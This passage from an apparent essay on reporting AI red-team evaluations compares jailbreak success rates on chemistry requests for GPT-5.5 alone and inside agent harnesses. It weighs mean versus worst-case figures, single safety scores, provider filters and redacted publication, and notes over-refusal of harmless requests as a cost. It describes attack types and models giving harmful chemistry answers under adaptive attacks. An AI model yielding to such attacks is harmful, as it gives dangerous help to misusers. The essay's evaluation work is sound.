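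7. **Send harmless requests through the same setups.** A harness that lowers the ASR may simply make the model refuse more of everything. One that raises the ASR may also stop the model from refusing legitimate chemistry.

With the published results filled in, the report for GPT-5.5 looks like this:

| | Direct | Persona | Fixed rewording | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR, base model** | 4% (2/50) | 20% (10/50) | 26% (13/50) | 2% (1/50) |
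| 95% interval | 0.5–14% | 10–34% | 15–40% | 0.05–11% |
| **ASR, ChemToolAgent** | 8% (4/50) | 28% (14/50) | 32% (16/50) | 60% (30/50) |
| 95% interval | 2–19% | 16–42% | 20–47% | 45–74% |
| **Difference, in points** | +4 | +8 | +6 | +58 |
| Refusal rate, base model | 94% | 67% | 72% | 80% |
| Refusal rate, ChemToolAgent | 73% | 43% | 49% | 6% |
| Attempts per request | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 search, 3 attempts judged |
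| Judge checked by experts | No | No | No | No |
| Harmless requests | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The intervals are exact and calculated from the counts. In the first three columns, the ASR is pass@3, but the refusal rate is an average over the three runs. Lee and colleagues could not calculate a refusal rate that matches pass@3 because their records don't show which requests the model refused more than once.

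Under the first three conditions, the harness raised the number of requests that got a harmful answer by two, four and three. Each increase is below the six needed to rule out chance in a paired test. The adaptive result is much clearer, because the base model gave a harmful answer to only one request. At most one request can therefore have switched from harmful to harmless, while at least 29 switched from harmless to harmful.

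The refusal rates show a change that barely appears in the ASR. GPT-5.5 refused 21 to 24 percentage points less often inside ChemToolAgent under all three single-turn conditions, but few of the additional answers were harmful. Under direct requests, the share of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful rose from about 3% to about 23%. The harness therefore seems to weaken refusals even where it barely changes the ASR, although the keyword search used to count refusals may have missed some.

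The table supports a conclusion of two sentences:

> On these fifty chemistry requests, GPT-5.5 under an adaptive attack gave harmful answers 2% of the time on its own and 60% of the time inside ChemToolAgent, according to a judge that nobody has checked against experts. Under the other three conditions, the model refused less often inside ChemToolAgent, but the rise in harmful answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

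It would be a mistake to add that the harness makes GPT-5.5 thirty times as easy to attack, because the base model gave only one harmful answer and a second would have halved that figure.

### The mean, the worst case and the full table

Two setups with eight results between them fit comfortably in a table. Lee and colleagues' whole experiment has 96 attack success rates, and most readers will want something shorter. An evaluator could give the mean across conditions or the highest rate under any of them, but these can rank the same systems differently:

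| GPT-5.5 | Direct | Persona | Fixed rewording | Adaptive | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 20% | 26% | 2% | 13% | 26% |
| In ChemToolAgent | 8% | 28% | 32% | 60% | 32% | 60% |
| In DrugAgent | 50% | 52% | 50% | 38% | 47.5% | 52% |

DrugAgent looks more dangerous when judged by its mean rate, and ChemToolAgent when judged by its highest rate. Their highest rates differ by only four requests, so the order could reverse in a second run. Under direct requests, DrugAgent's rate is 50% and ChemToolAgent's is 8%, a gap far too large to reverse that way. A university worried about students who ask a dangerous question without any tricks should avoid DrugAgent, while a company worried about determined attackers has little reason to prefer either. Only the full table gives both the university and the company the figures they need.

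An evaluator can also easily change the mean by choosing different conditions. Without the adaptive attack, ChemToolAgent's mean falls to about 23% and the base model's rises to about 17%, so the apparent effect of the harness shrinks from 19 points to 6. A developer who wanted a low mean could add several conditions that rarely work. The mean would be useful if the evaluator weighted each condition by how often real users behave that way, but nobody knows those proportions for attackers.

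The argument for reporting the worst case is that an attacker can use whichever method works, so averaging in the methods that fail understates the danger.

However, the highest rate can only stay the same or rise as an evaluator tries more conditions. Suppose that one laboratory tests GPT-5.5 on its own with direct requests and the adaptive attack, and another laboratory runs all four conditions. The first reports a worst case of 4% and the second 26%. The second laboratory's evaluation is better, but it makes the same model look more than six times as dangerous. Developers who publish their own worst cases therefore have a reason to test fewer conditions.

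Part of the increase can be due to chance, just as the best of many prompts can score well by luck. Running the worst condition again on new requests removes this effect.

If a person tries every method, the highest rate for any single method is only the minimum share of requests that will get a harmful answer. For the base model, the share that gets one with at least one method is between 26%, if the other methods succeeded only where the best one did, and 52%, if no two methods succeeded on the same request. For ChemToolAgent, it is between 60% and 100%. The published totals can't narrow these ranges, but results for each request would give the exact shares. An evaluator can publish those results under code numbers without revealing the requests.

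Evaluators can compare developers fairly by running the same conditions on every model, as FAR.AI did. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) also introduces a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", a baseline that defines the attacks a leading model should withstand. If every developer reported results for those attacks, a developer would not look worse for having tested more than others.

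If the list of attacks is fixed, developers can train their models to resist exactly those attacks. An evaluator can address this by reporting both the worst case on the shared list and the worst case after a further search. The report should state how many conditions the search covered. Readers would use the first figure to compare models and the second to learn how much the list misses.

### The case for a single score

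Someone choosing between dozens of models can't study a large table for each. To help with this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a single score, the Safety Index, which combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests, including FORTRESS, and the fifth checks whether a model still refuses under common adversarial techniques.

The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer. This makes a single score easier to defend.

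The weights still affect the ranking. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores (2 × 95 + 60) / 3, or about 83. A model that refuses 80% and answers 90% gets the same score. With equal weights the second model leads 85 to 77.5, and with triple weight on refusals the first leads 86 to 82.5. The right weighting depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unhelpful refusal, which no measurement can settle. Scale Labs, which publishes the original FORTRESS results, avoids the problem by reporting risk and over-refusal as separate scores.

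A broad index is also a poor measure of chemical safety. It covers several categories of harm, one of which combines chemical weapons with biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. If chemistry made up 5% of the harmful requests, a model's refusal rate on chemistry could drop from 95% to 35%, and its overall refusal rate would fall by only three percentage points. Because the index counts refusals, it could also make a model such as GPT-6-Luna, which often gave harmless answers without refusing, look more dangerous than it is.

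Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer runs there, and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. It aims to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. Somebody who downloads a model can leave out the filters, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

That is a sensible way to compare what such a person could get from each model, but it can't show which model has the better refusal training. Suppose two models would each refuse 70% of harmful requests on their own, and the closed one also has a filter that catches two-thirds of the rest. The closed model would then score 90% and the open one 70%, even though the models themselves refuse equally often. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models came out worst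 in Gray Swan's tests too. A ranking alone can't show how much of such a gap comes from filters and how much from training.

The cloud company Ubicloud handles filters differently in its safety score. It leaves out any request that the provider blocked before the model received it, and reports those requests separately. If a provider blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 20 of the other 40, the product has stopped 80% of the requests, but the model has refused only 50% of those it received. The 80% figure suits a customer who will use the product as sold, and the 50% figure suits a developer who plans to build on the model without the provider's filter, so it would help to publish both.

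The Safety Index may also understate the safety of an open-weight model that a company runs behind its own filter, and overstate the safety of one whose refusals an attacker has fine-tuned away, unless the tests already include such fine-tuning. Artificial Analysis wants the index to help people choose a model for their own use, but the test setup represents an attacker.

Several of the organisations that helped develop or support the risk categories behind the index, including Nvidia and Microsoft, make AI models. This is another reason for readers to look at the separate results as well as the total, though it doesn't mean these organisations influenced the scores. A single score is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A buyer who cares about chemistry can then compare the shortlisted models' chemistry results in the setup that resembles the intended use.

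### Publishing details without helping attackers

A detailed report could help people who would misuse the model, because they could copy a successful attack prompt, and an example of a harmful answer may contain usable chemistry. Reed and colleagues suggest this concern may be one reason developers say so little about elicitation. Another is that good elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

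Most of what a reader needs is much less sensitive. The report on GPT-5.5 above contains rates, counts, refusals and the number of attempts, none of which would help anyone write an attack. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out, if readers can still see how difficult the task is. A developer can also state how many techniques the testers used and how many hours they spent, without describing the techniques.

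STREAM allows a developer to show an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, the parts that have to stay secret. If the organisation publicly confirms that it has seen them, the report loses no points for leaving them out. This third-party attestation can also cover commercial secrets. It discourages developers from using safety as an excuse to hide unflattering results, because somebody outside the company knows what is missing.

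The value of an attestation depends on what the outside organisation did. Reading a description of the methods is a weaker check than repeating some of the tests, so a useful attestation would state which of these the organisation did and name the model version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their findings so that it could try to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final version. Without a check on the final version, an attestation about the snapshot would not necessarily apply to the product on sale.

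Outside testers have reason to keep their questions from the developer, who could train the model on them. Anthropic says its external testers use a connection that does not store their requests or the model's answers. The Future of Life Institute's list of commitments that protect external tests includes a promise not to store or analyse such material without permission.

Even after redaction, a table that ranks systems by how easily they give harmful help shows an attacker which one to try, and FAR.AI warns that people whom one model refuses can move to another. But the low prices FAR.AI reports suggest that an attacker could find the weak systems without a published ranking, while customers and regulators are less likely to run such tests themselves. An evaluator can reduce the remaining risk by telling the developer first and allowing a fixed time for repairs before publishing. This works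 less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.
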